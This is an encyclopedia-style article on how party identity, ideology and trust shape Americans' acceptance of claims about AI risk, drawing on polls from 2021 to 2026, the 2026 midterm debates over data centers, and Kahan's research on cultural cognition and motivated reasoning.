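# How party, ideology and trust shape public acceptance of claims about AI risk

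## What it means to accept a claim about AI risk

A claim about artificial intelligence (AI) risk is a statement that AI causes or may cause a specific harm. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, scientists, company executives, politicians and campaigners have warned the public of harms ranging from biased decisions to human extinction. Political scientists, psychologists and communication researchers study who accepts or rejects these warnings and why. Much of the American research focuses on political party because Democrats and Republicans have long disagreed about other scientific warnings, especially about climate change.

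### Three kinds of claim

Some claims about AI risk concern harms that already occur. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of people without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says these harms are well documented but systematic data on how common they are remain scarce. Automated decisions that reproduce social biases are also an existing harm.

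Claims of economic harm include predictions that AI will destroy jobs, lower wages or widen inequality. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect employment and pay to fall significantly. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence up to December 2025 and found no change in overall employment, but some signs of declining demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

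The most far-reaching claims are about loss of control or catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged that the systems they reviewed could not yet pose this risk but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

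The three kinds rest on different evidence, which is the main reason to distinguish them. Researchers can count victims of fraud, but for harms that depend on future systems they have only models, laboratory studies and theoretical arguments. Someone can therefore accept that AI helps fraudsters and doubt that it will end civilization without contradiction.

Ordinary respondents seem to make a similar distinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Questions about existential risks formed one group and questions about immediate risks another. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), however, 1,800 Americans rated four statements, on job loss, losing control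 over our lives, military escalation and existential threats to humanity, and their answers were consistent enough to form a single scale (an alpha of 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect consistency). Both findings can be right, because none of the four statements concerns a harm already under way, and a person who is pessimistic about technology will tend to agree with most warnings while still ranking some above others.

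The line between catastrophic and other harms is also blurry. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between them. Cyberattacks, for example, are hard to classify because criminals already use AI in them, and a severe enough attack could be a catastrophe.

### Worry, belief and policy

Worry about AI is a feeling, and it may have no specific object. Belief is a judgment that a particular claim is true or probable. Policy support means wanting the government to take a particular action. A retired engineer might think there is a one in ten chance that AI will escape human control within his grandchildren's lifetime. He takes the claim seriously but doesn't worry about it, and he opposes any slowdown in AI development because he thinks China would not slow down too. His daughter might find the claim far-fetched but want strict rules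 on AI because she distrusts the companies that make it.

Survey respondents also separate these things. In a September 2026 survey for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most thought the country had to develop AI to stay competitive, and they also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from it.

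People can also worry about a risk without treating it as a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say that loss of control concerns them. In the paper's own survey of five countries, from June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The paper argues for a campaigning strategy, and its survey predates the events of 2026, so the ranking may have changed. The distinction still holds, because a person can tell an interviewer that a risk concerns them and never think of it again.

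Believing a claim about AI risk involves several judgments. Hoes and Gilardi first asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, then realized that this question combined them. In later studies they asked separately what AI is capable of, how likely an outcome is within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. Respondents rated existential risks well below immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. Many people who dismiss an extinction warning are therefore disputing its probability.

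Politics can affect one part of accepting a claim about AI risk and not another. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Democratic and Republican officials differed less over what AI would do than over what government should do about it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) mapped the statistical dependencies between survey answers. Other answers were linked to support for legal rules mostly through people's judgment of whether existing rules went far enough, and ideology had little direct link to that support. These links are correlations, so they cannot show what causes what. Still, a party difference over an AI law is weak evidence of a party difference over the danger.

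A person accepts a claim if, after encountering it, they come to believe it or think it more probable. A pollster who asks "how concerned are you about AI?" measures concern, which is related to acceptance but different from it.

### Party, ideology and the gap between parties

Party identity is a person's sense of being a Democrat or a Republican. Ideology is where a person stands between liberal and conservative. Mason (2018), in *Ideologues without Issues*, distinguishes two forms of ideology, the positions people hold on issues and their attachment to the label "liberal" or "conservative", which can work as a group membership of its own. Neither form fully matches party identity.

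In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favored strict AI regulation (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). Party identity had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology, age, race, education, income and gender. But people may take part of their ideology from their party, in which case controlling for ideology also removes some of the party's influence.

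A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer to a question. Its size depends heavily on the question. In an October 2026 poll reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, while most people in both parties wanted government to keep AI under human control.

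Party sorting is the growing match between people's party and their views on issues. In the mid-twentieth century the Democrats had a large conservative wing and the Republicans a large liberal one. According to Stanford Magazine's *Polarization Is Not the Problem*, sorting began among members of Congress in the late 1950s or earlier and hardly showed among voters until the 1980s. Levendusky, in *The Partisan Sort*, argues that most voters sorted themselves in response to leaders who had moved apart, without becoming more extreme themselves. Others doubt that sorting can be separated from polarization. In Government Executive's *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (2013), a scholar of the subject calls them two sides of the same phenomenon. Both sides agree that party and ideology now go together far more than they did. Abramowitz, a political scientist who has traced this in half a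 century of national election surveys, adds that views on particular issues now align with them too.

Sorting can widen the gap between the parties without anyone changing their mind about AI. If Republicans who fear AI become Democrats, the gap grows. Downey points out in *Polarization and partisan sorting* that each party's members change over time as people switch parties and the young replace the old. This turnover could matter for AI, since Americans under 30 worry about it more than those over 60.

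### What an experiment can show

Researchers use survey experiments to learn how people receive a claim. They randomly assign some respondents to see a message and others to a control group that sees a neutral message or none, then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance in party, age and other traits, so the difference between their answers estimates the effect of the message. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI and the control group read none. The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

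In a hypothetical survey, a researcher shows half of the Democrats and half of the Republicans a message stating that AI systems may escape human control, then asks all respondents whether they believe that claim.

| Invented figures | Without the message | With the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who believe the claim | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| Republicans who believe the claim | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
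| Partisan gap | 20 points | 20 points | none |

Republicans accepted the message as much as Democrats did, but they started lower, so the gap between the parties is 20 points both before and after the message. A newspaper that polled the country only after everyone had read the message would report that gap, and its readers might wrongly conclude that Republicans had refused to listen.

A change in the gap would be no easier to interpret from polls. If only Democrats came across the message, belief might rise from 60% to 65% among Democrats and stay at 40% among Republicans, producing a gap of 25 points without any Republican having rejected the message. The gap would also be 25 points if Democrats had all heard the message long ago and stayed at 60%, while Republicans read it, reacted against it and fell from 40% to 35%. Only an experiment, which controls who sees the message, can distinguish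 these explanations.

Whether a message persuades Republicans as much as Democrats depends on how the effect is measured. Suppose a message raises belief in a claim by five percentage points in each party. If 40% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans did not already believe the claim, the message persuades one in eight of those Democrats but one in twelve of those Republicans. Most researchers compare percentage points, and by that measure the message has the same effect on both parties. Statisticians call a difference in effect between groups an interaction. A study has less statistical power to detect an interaction than to detect the effect itself, meaning that it is less likely to find one that exists.

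The pattern in the table occurs in real surveys. Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'* describes a January 2019 experiment in which 60% of respondents asked about "jobs" said plenty were available locally, compared with 48% of those asked about "good jobs". Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats overall, and adding "good" lowered the figure in both parties.

Experiments have their own weaknesses, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes. Inattentive respondents may barely read the message. People who have heard it elsewhere may not change their answers, because it had already influenced them before the survey. This is a growing problem for studies of AI warnings, which are often in the news. An effect found in a survey may also fail to appear in ordinary life.

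### Four explanations, and the climate comparison

Researchers have four main explanations for a partisan gap in belief. People may practice identity-protective reasoning, judging evidence by whether accepting it would put them at odds with their own group. One test of this is whether the same message drives the parties further apart. People may also follow party cues, signals of where their party or its leaders stand, in which case opinion should shift when the leaders do. They may rely on source trust, their sense of whether the speaker is competent, honest and not merely serving an interest. The test here is whether the same words persuade more when they come from a different speaker. Finally, people may differ mainly in their prior views, what they believed before meeting the claim. If so, both parties should move by similar amounts after hearing it, as in the invented example, a pattern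 known as parallel updating. More than one explanation can be true at once, and how much each contributes can vary from claim to claim.

Most of the evidence on how party, ideology and trust affect acceptance of such claims comes from climate change and vaccines. In both cases, scientists made claims about a danger or a remedy, Americans divided over them by party or ideology, and researchers had years to study the division. AI campaigners take the climate case as a warning. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay for people who want to alert the public to AI, notes that half the public grew more skeptical of human-caused warming even as expert opinion converged.

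By early 2025, liberals and conservatives differed much less in their views of AI scientists than in their views of climate scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate scientists on qualities such as competence and honesty. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on a five-point scale, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. The researchers concluded that AI had not become a politicized science, "at least yet".

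The comparison with climate change is also weaker than it looks in one respect, because AI scientists build the technology they warn about. In the study by Walter and colleagues, respondents gave AI scientists their lowest mark on unintended consequences. Distrust of climate scientists is a reason to doubt that the planet is warming dangerously, whereas distrust of AI scientists may be a reason to believe that AI is dangerous.

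## How Democrats and Republicans have differed on AI risk since 2021

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It counts independents who lean toward a party as supporters of that party. In June 2026, for the first time, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they were more concerned than excited.

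| "More concerned than excited" | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | −14 points |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | −14 points |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | −13 points |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | −9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | +1 point |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | +7 points |

Concern about AI rose 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, so the gap between the parties barely changed. This fits the idea that both parties responded similarly to the same news, although a poll cannot show what news each group had heard.

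Republican concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% by 2025. Democratic concern stayed at 46% until 2024, then rose ten points in two years. The national figure stayed between 50% and 52% throughout, so it did not show either change.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell. The share with mixed feelings grew from 31% to 40%, which accounts for nearly all of that drop, while the share who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9% to 10%. Among Democrats, the share with mixed feelings fell from 40% to 34%, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 12% to 9%.

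### Where the change came from

Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew Research Center found no significant change among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans. If liberals make up about half of all Democrats, their 18-point rise would account for about nine points of the party's ten-point increase.

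In 2023, liberal Democrats were about as likely as Democrats overall to be mainly concerned about AI (45% against 46%). By 2026, the share among liberal Democrats had risen 18 points and was seven points above the party average. Views on AI have begun to line up with the labels "liberal" and "conservative", as one would expect from party sorting. The surveys do not show how many people changed their minds and how many changed their party or label. But people usually switch parties slowly, so such a large change in three years probably means that many liberal Democrats became more concerned about AI.

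The reversal is also hard to explain by lasting traits, such as a general wariness of new things among conservatives. That wariness could have explained why Republicans worried more about AI in 2023, but conservative Republicans became less worried over the next three years, even as the technology grew more powerful.

Expectations about jobs changed differently from concern about AI. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%. Democrats overtook Republicans on this question too, but almost entirely because Democrats' expectations changed. Republican concern about AI fell by six points over the same two years, while the share of Republicans expecting job losses hardly changed. So some Republicans became less concerned about AI while still believing one of the main warnings about it.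 They may have come to expect more benefits to offset the losses, or they may have become less willing to call themselves concerned, but these two questions can't show which.

### Findings of agreement from 2025

Several studies from 2025 described AI as an issue with little partisan division. Eichen and colleagues found that April that majorities in both parties supported strict regulation, and early that year Walter and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives differed little in their opinions of AI scientists. Fox News reported "rare bipartisan agreement" in its December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, which a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran together. Among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, more than four in ten expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor.

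These findings were sound for their time but no longer describe public concern accurately. In the yearly series, the two parties' lines crossed in 2025, at 50% and 51%. Such close figures in a single year can come from a stable consensus or from two groups passing each other as they move toward opposite positions, and only later surveys can show which.

The December survey already showed signs of the second. Sixty-three percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Worry had grown by 13 points among liberals and 10 among Democrats, and the network did not list Republicans or conservatives among the groups with notable increases. Eight in ten voters favored developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. Most voters in every group held this view, but Democrats and liberals were more likely to hold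 it than Republicans and conservatives.

The survey's finding on inequality may well still hold, since it concerned a specific harm and the later polls did not repeat the question. General concern about AI does not always match belief in particular harms, as answers to the jobs question show.

### Why the gaps were wider in the autumn of 2026

Polls from the autumn of 2026 found much larger differences between the parties than Pew Research Center had found in June. In an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points between Democrats and Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too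 slow". Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast", by roughly 25 points based on the round numbers reported in the Los Angeles Times.

The gap between the parties was seven points in June and more than 20 in September and October. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, but the three polls also asked different questions. Pew Research Center asked people to weigh concern against excitement about AI in daily life, which for many people means chatbots, customer service and schoolwork. YouGov's figure covers only danger. "Too fast" is a judgment about pace, which had become a political dispute by October, with AI executives calling for a slowdown and President Trump resisting one.

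A 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, interviewed by the Associated Press, shows how much the choice of question can matter. She expected people to overuse AI and become lazy as a result, and she feared a loss of personal connection. She also thought AI was wonderful for some purposes, and said of its pace that "the speed doesn't really bother me". On Pew Research Center's question, she would probably have been among the concerned or in the middle, but on the question about pace she would have been among the unworried.

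The size of a gap also depends on the cutoff above which a pollster counts people as worried. Suppose that worry about AI runs on a scale from 0 to 100, that Democrats average 60 and Republicans 50, and that the answers in each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The table shows what three pollsters would report if each used a different cutoff.

| Invented figures | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
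|---|---|---|---|
| Worry above 20 ("at all worried") | 98% | 93% | 4 points |
| Worry above 55 ("worried") | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Worry above 80 ("extremely worried") | 16% | 7% | 9 points |

The parties' averages are the same distance apart in every row, and the 4 in the first row was calculated from unrounded figures. The gap in the share above the cutoff is widest when the cutoff falls between the two averages, and it shrinks when nearly everyone or hardly anyone is above it. This cannot explain the small gap in June, because about half of each party chose "more concerned than excited", and a real difference should be easiest to see in that range. The content of the question is the likelier reason.

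Timing could still account for part of the difference. In the yearly series, the balance shifted toward Democrats by ten points between 2024 and 2025 and by six points in the following year. At that rate, three or four months would add two or three points to the seven found in June. Timing alone would explain the autumn figures only if the parties had moved apart several times faster over the summer than in the previous two years. This is possible, since the dispute over a slowdown arose in those months, but it seems unlikely. Wording probably explains more of the difference than timing. A pollster could test this by asking one of the autumn questions again next year or by repeating the June question.

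In a survey of 1,000 people with about 400 supporters of each party, the margin of error for the difference between the parties is about seven points. A 24-point gap is well outside that margin, so chance explains little of it, but a seven-point gap would be barely distinguishable from none.

Questions that name a politician are also harder to interpret, because people who dislike that politician have a reason to answer critically that has nothing to do with AI. This applies to a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), in which most voters thought that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. It also applies to the 67% of adults who told the Associated Press and NORC that they disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue.

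### Which risks divide the parties

The October poll also asked how important it was for the government to pursue various goals on AI. About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many, again including most in both parties, said the same of protecting workers. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to consider it important to minimize environmental harm, while Republicans were more likely to prioritize economic growth and competition with countries such as China.

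The agreement on protecting workers fits the other evidence on jobs. Large majorities of both parties, 75% of one and 68% of the other, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In December 2025, similar shares of each party expected it to widen inequality. Workers in both parties can picture the harm in their own lives. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

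Agreement on human control is harder to interpret, because people can support the goal without thinking AI is likely to escape. The goal is also easy to endorse, and when eight in ten people endorse a goal, there is little room for a gap between the parties, as in the first row of the invented table. Democrats and Republicans may therefore give the same answer about the goal while differing considerably on how likely or serious a loss of control would be. YouGov's figures on "very serious" risks suggest that they do differ on seriousness, though those figures cover AI risks in general.

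The party divide over AI's effects on the environment probably grew out of the one over climate change, which existed long before data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, became a local issue. Competition with China is a reason to accept the risks of AI, not a risk that AI poses. Republicans can therefore agree with Democrats that a harm is real and still give more weight to what the country might lose by slowing down. Slightly fewer than half of all adults in the poll called competing with China highly important, making it one of the less popular goals.

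Data centers combine several of these concerns. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,000 adults from August 2026. In it, 65% opposed the construction of data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between the parties is as large as the gap on "very serious" risks, but a majority of each party was opposed.

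The researchers asked people to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned environmental harm, such as water use, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% higher utility bills. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, says instead that voters' main worry is the price of electricity. Either way, most objections concern a data center's local effects. Someone who opposes one may have no opinion about whether AI is dangerous, so the election results may not reflect views on AI risk.

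### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, after a campaign in which many of their candidates attacked data centers. Much of the evidence on what voters had in mind comes from exit polls, which now combine interviews at polling places with interviews before election day. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, advised readers to treat exit poll results as estimates, especially the earliest ones, which pollsters have not yet adjusted to match the actual vote.

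According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities, nationally and in every state with a close Senate race, opposed having one built in their community, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. A majority of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and they tended to oppose data centers. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to them.

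The poll does not show that worry about AI won the election for the Democrats, partly because voters could name as many major factors as they liked. CBS News (2026) reported that roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about the same share said so of the cost of living. Just over half named data centers, so at least about four-fifths of that group must also have named the cost of living, and their votes may have had little to do with AI.

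Few voters chose AI when they had to pick a single issue. Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported CNN's election-night figures, in which 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. These add up to 100%, so AI was evidently not an option. In an October NBC News poll that did include it, 3% of voters chose AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Reason replies that the figure would have been zero in 2024 and that anger over data centers adds to the wider anger about prices. Both points are fair, but if voters care about data centers because of electricity bills, the votes that data centers moved reflect concern about the cost of living more than about AI.

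President Trump was a more obvious influence on the midterms. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to him and just under two in ten to express support (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on the president and also pointed to voters' negative views of the economy.

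The other difficulty is that Democrats now worry more about AI than Republicans do, so worried people would vote more Democratic even if AI had not changed a single vote. Suppose an electorate has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and no independents, and everyone votes for their own party. If 53% of the Democrats and 29% of the Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious, as in the YouGov poll, then Democrats make up about 65% of the people who hold that view. A pollster would find a Democratic lead of about 30 points in this group, even though AI had no effect on the election.

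Researchers tried to address this problem in the August survey by controlling for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. Among people who opposed data centers in their communities, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with an intention to vote Democratic after these controls. This is the best evidence that the issue itself moved some votes, but it is a correlation based on what people planned to do in August. A Republican who had soured on Trump over prices could have turned against both Republican candidates and the data centers Trump was promoting. Controlling for party would not rule this out, because the person would still be a Republican.

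Most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area, according to CBS News, but they still voted predominantly for Republicans. The issue often gave them no reason to switch parties, since many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction as election day approached. Reason magazine says this also explains why Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, because the issue no longer set Democrats apart once candidates in both parties opposed data centers. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to try the message.

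The ballot measures offer a cleaner test because people voted on them without choosing a party. Voters approved nearly all of the 41 local measures against data centers (40 according to The Conversation, 39 according to Reason). The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine, but also a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. These results are strong evidence that opposition to construction crosses party lines, but weak evidence about belief in the dangers of AI, because a voter can object to the water use and noise without worrying about AI itself.

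*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, November 25, 2026) reported that Hart Research had found Democrats 21 points ahead on AI data centers among voters in battleground states. Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicized the result, has an interest in persuading candidates to campaign on the subject. Before the election, however, an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI as a whole. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

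## The view that people defend their group's position

Between 2023 and 2026, liberal Democrats grew much more concerned about AI and conservative Republicans less so, although both saw the same advances in the technology. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, attributes such disagreements to identity-protective reasoning. He and several psychologists developed the idea while studying American disputes over climate change, nuclear power, guns and vaccines. They call it cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values.

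### Why it can pay to conform

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) make the argument with two examples in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. If a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City says he is anxious about climate change, his coworkers may shun him. An English professor in Boston risks the same treatment if she tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Neither can affect the climate, because one person's purchases and votes are too small to matter. A mistaken belief about warming therefore does them almost no harm, but an unpopular one could lose them friends and support.

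On this account, people act reasonably when they conform to their group, though they don't weigh the consequences. They unconsciously look for and trust information that supports the values they share with their group. When millions of people do this at once, their country may take too long to recognize a danger that threatens everyone.

Much the same argument applies to AI. A teacher's opinion on whether AI could escape human control will not change what OpenAI or Google builds, but it might change how her friends see her. The argument holds only if her friends treat an opinion about AI as a sign of what sort of person she is.

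### How researchers measure worldviews

Kahan and his colleagues sort people by their values rather than their party, using a scheme from the anthropologist Mary Douglas. The scheme classifies people's preferences about how society should work along two dimensions. The first runs from hierarchical people, who think authority and duties should depend on fairly fixed traits such as gender and class, to egalitarians, who think such traits should not matter. The second runs from individualists, who expect people to look after themselves without help or interference, to communitarians, who think society is responsible for its members' welfare and may limit their choices to protect it.

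Respondents say how far they agree with a list of statements. One statement about hierarchy is that many social problems come from the decline of the family in which the man works and the woman stays home. The answers place each person on a grid with four corners. Kahan's studies mostly compare two opposite corners, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians.

These two groups should disagree about the risks of industry. Hierarchical individualists value commerce and sense that acknowledging such risks would justify restricting it. Egalitarian communitarians already blame commerce for inequality, so they readily believe it is also dangerous.

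Worldview and party overlap only loosely. In the 2012 study, the average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Even so, the two groups differed more over climate change than political measures alone would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. Most surveys about AI compare the parties, so they could miss part of a division over values.

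### Evidence from climate change and vaccines

In a 2011 experiment, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked a large, nationally representative sample of Americans whether particular scientists were experts. They varied each scientist's position on a disputed risk, such as climate change. People were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when his conclusion suited their worldview. Hierarchical individualists tended to doubt the expertise of a scientist who warned about the climate, while egalitarian communitarians tended to doubt the expertise of one who played down the danger.

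If people count only those they recognize as experts, each side can sincerely believe that most experts agree with it. This is one reason Kahan doubts that publicizing expert agreement will end such disputes. But the result could also arise without group loyalty. Most people would think less of a doctor who told them smoking was harmless, because they already have good reason to believe otherwise. A later section takes up this explanation.

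The 2012 study used a survey of 1,540 adults to test a common explanation for public apathy about climate change, that people know too little science to understand the danger. The researchers measured science literacy with basic questions on physics and biology, and numeracy, the ability to use quantitative information, with 14 mathematical word problems. If ignorance were the cause, people with higher scores should be more concerned about the climate, and the two worldview groups should differ less among high scorers.

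On a scale of risk from 0 to 10, egalitarian communitarians rated climate change 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists rated it 3.15. Concern rose slightly with science literacy and numeracy among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap was widest among people with the highest scores. The same pattern held for nuclear power.

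These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.12 means that knowledge accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in hierarchical individualists' concern. The gap is more than four points, and the survey is better evidence that knowledge does not close it than that knowledge widens it much. Knowledgeable people may also follow politics more closely and so know better what their side thinks. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed experimental testing.

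An earlier experiment came closer to observing the process. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (2010), Kahan, Braman and colleagues studied opinions of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. In 2007, when states were arguing over whether to require the vaccine for schoolgirls, the researchers recruited 1,538 American adults. Some read no arguments, some read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against, and some read the same two arguments, each under a photograph of a fictional professor and a list of his books.

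The titles hinted at the professors' values. One professor had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, another *People Before Profit!* The researchers tested the four fictional professors beforehand until people reliably guessed a different worldview for each. All four were white men, so that race and gender would not influence the results. They were then paired with arguments at random.

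| Perceived risk of the vaccine (higher means more risk and less benefit, four-point scale) | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments with no source given | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Hierarchical individualist argues against the vaccine, egalitarian communitarian for it | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same two professors, with their arguments swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

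Reading both sides of the argument more than tripled the gap, as Kahan expected. Both groups came to see more risk, but hierarchical individualists moved by 0.71 points and egalitarian communitarians by 0.30. When the professors argued the opposite of what their values suggested, the gap was 0.16, the same as among people who had read nothing.

The last two rows of the table are a statistical model's estimates of how people would react to advocates whose values were very close to or very far from their own. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in people's answers, so most differences of opinion about the vaccine had other sources. The researchers ran the part with the fictional professors four months after the rest, so comparisons between the two parts are less secure than comparisons within each. The swapped arguments are the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers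 assigned them at random and the words were identical.

### Whether better reasoners are more biased

Kahan and his colleagues went on to argue that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their group's position. The main evidence was an experiment reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, in which people read a small table of results that was misleading at first sight. For some, the table was presented as a study of a treatment for skin rashes, and for others as a study of gun control.

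| Invented figures | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that passed a gun law | 200 | 100 |
| Cities that did not | 90 | 30 |

The largest number in the table is 200, so a hasty reader will conclude that the law worked. But crime fell in 67% of the cities with the law and 75% of those without it, so the cities without it did better. Highly numerate people were much better at such problems when the subject was skin rashes. When the subject was gun control, answers divided along political lines, and the most numerate people were the most divided. Kahan proposed that people who are good with numbers use that ability selectively. An opponent of gun control would keep calculating until they saw that the first answer was wrong, while an equally numerate supporter would stop at 200.

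Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this result, known as motivated numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted one successful independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people favored their own side, but not that numerate people did so more.

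Kahan and Ellen Peters repeated their own experiment with a new sample and got the same result. They suggested that the failed replications came from small samples that did not represent the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They tested 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original study, on gun control and four other divisive subjects.

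People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer favored their own side. Numeracy also made them more accurate, by the same amount whether or not the answer favored their side. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points among the more numerate half. That difference could be due to chance, but Kahan had predicted more bias among the more numerate.

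The bias toward one's own side has held up much better than the claim about skill. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, it was still about 8 points after they adjusted for people's prior beliefs about the subject, which suggests that those beliefs do not fully explain it. But the bias does not appear on every subject. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people worked through similar tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well, even though these subjects divided the parties. *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, a more recent study, found that people favored evidence that agreed with their attitudes, but was inconclusive on whether numeracy changed this.

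These replications don't contradict the 2012 survey, which asked people what they believed about the climate, not how they read a table. People with different worldviews may well disagree more about the climate when they know more science. But there is now much less reason to think this happens because clever people are better at explaining away the evidence.

### When people dislike the remedy

People may also doubt a danger because they dislike what others propose to do about it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies. In three of them, Republicans' skepticism about environmental science came partly from a conflict between their values and the most widely discussed remedies. Conservatives were more likely to accept climate science after reading about solutions based on technology and free markets than after reading about government regulation. In the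 fourth study, which dealt with crime, supporters of gun control showed the same kind of skepticism.

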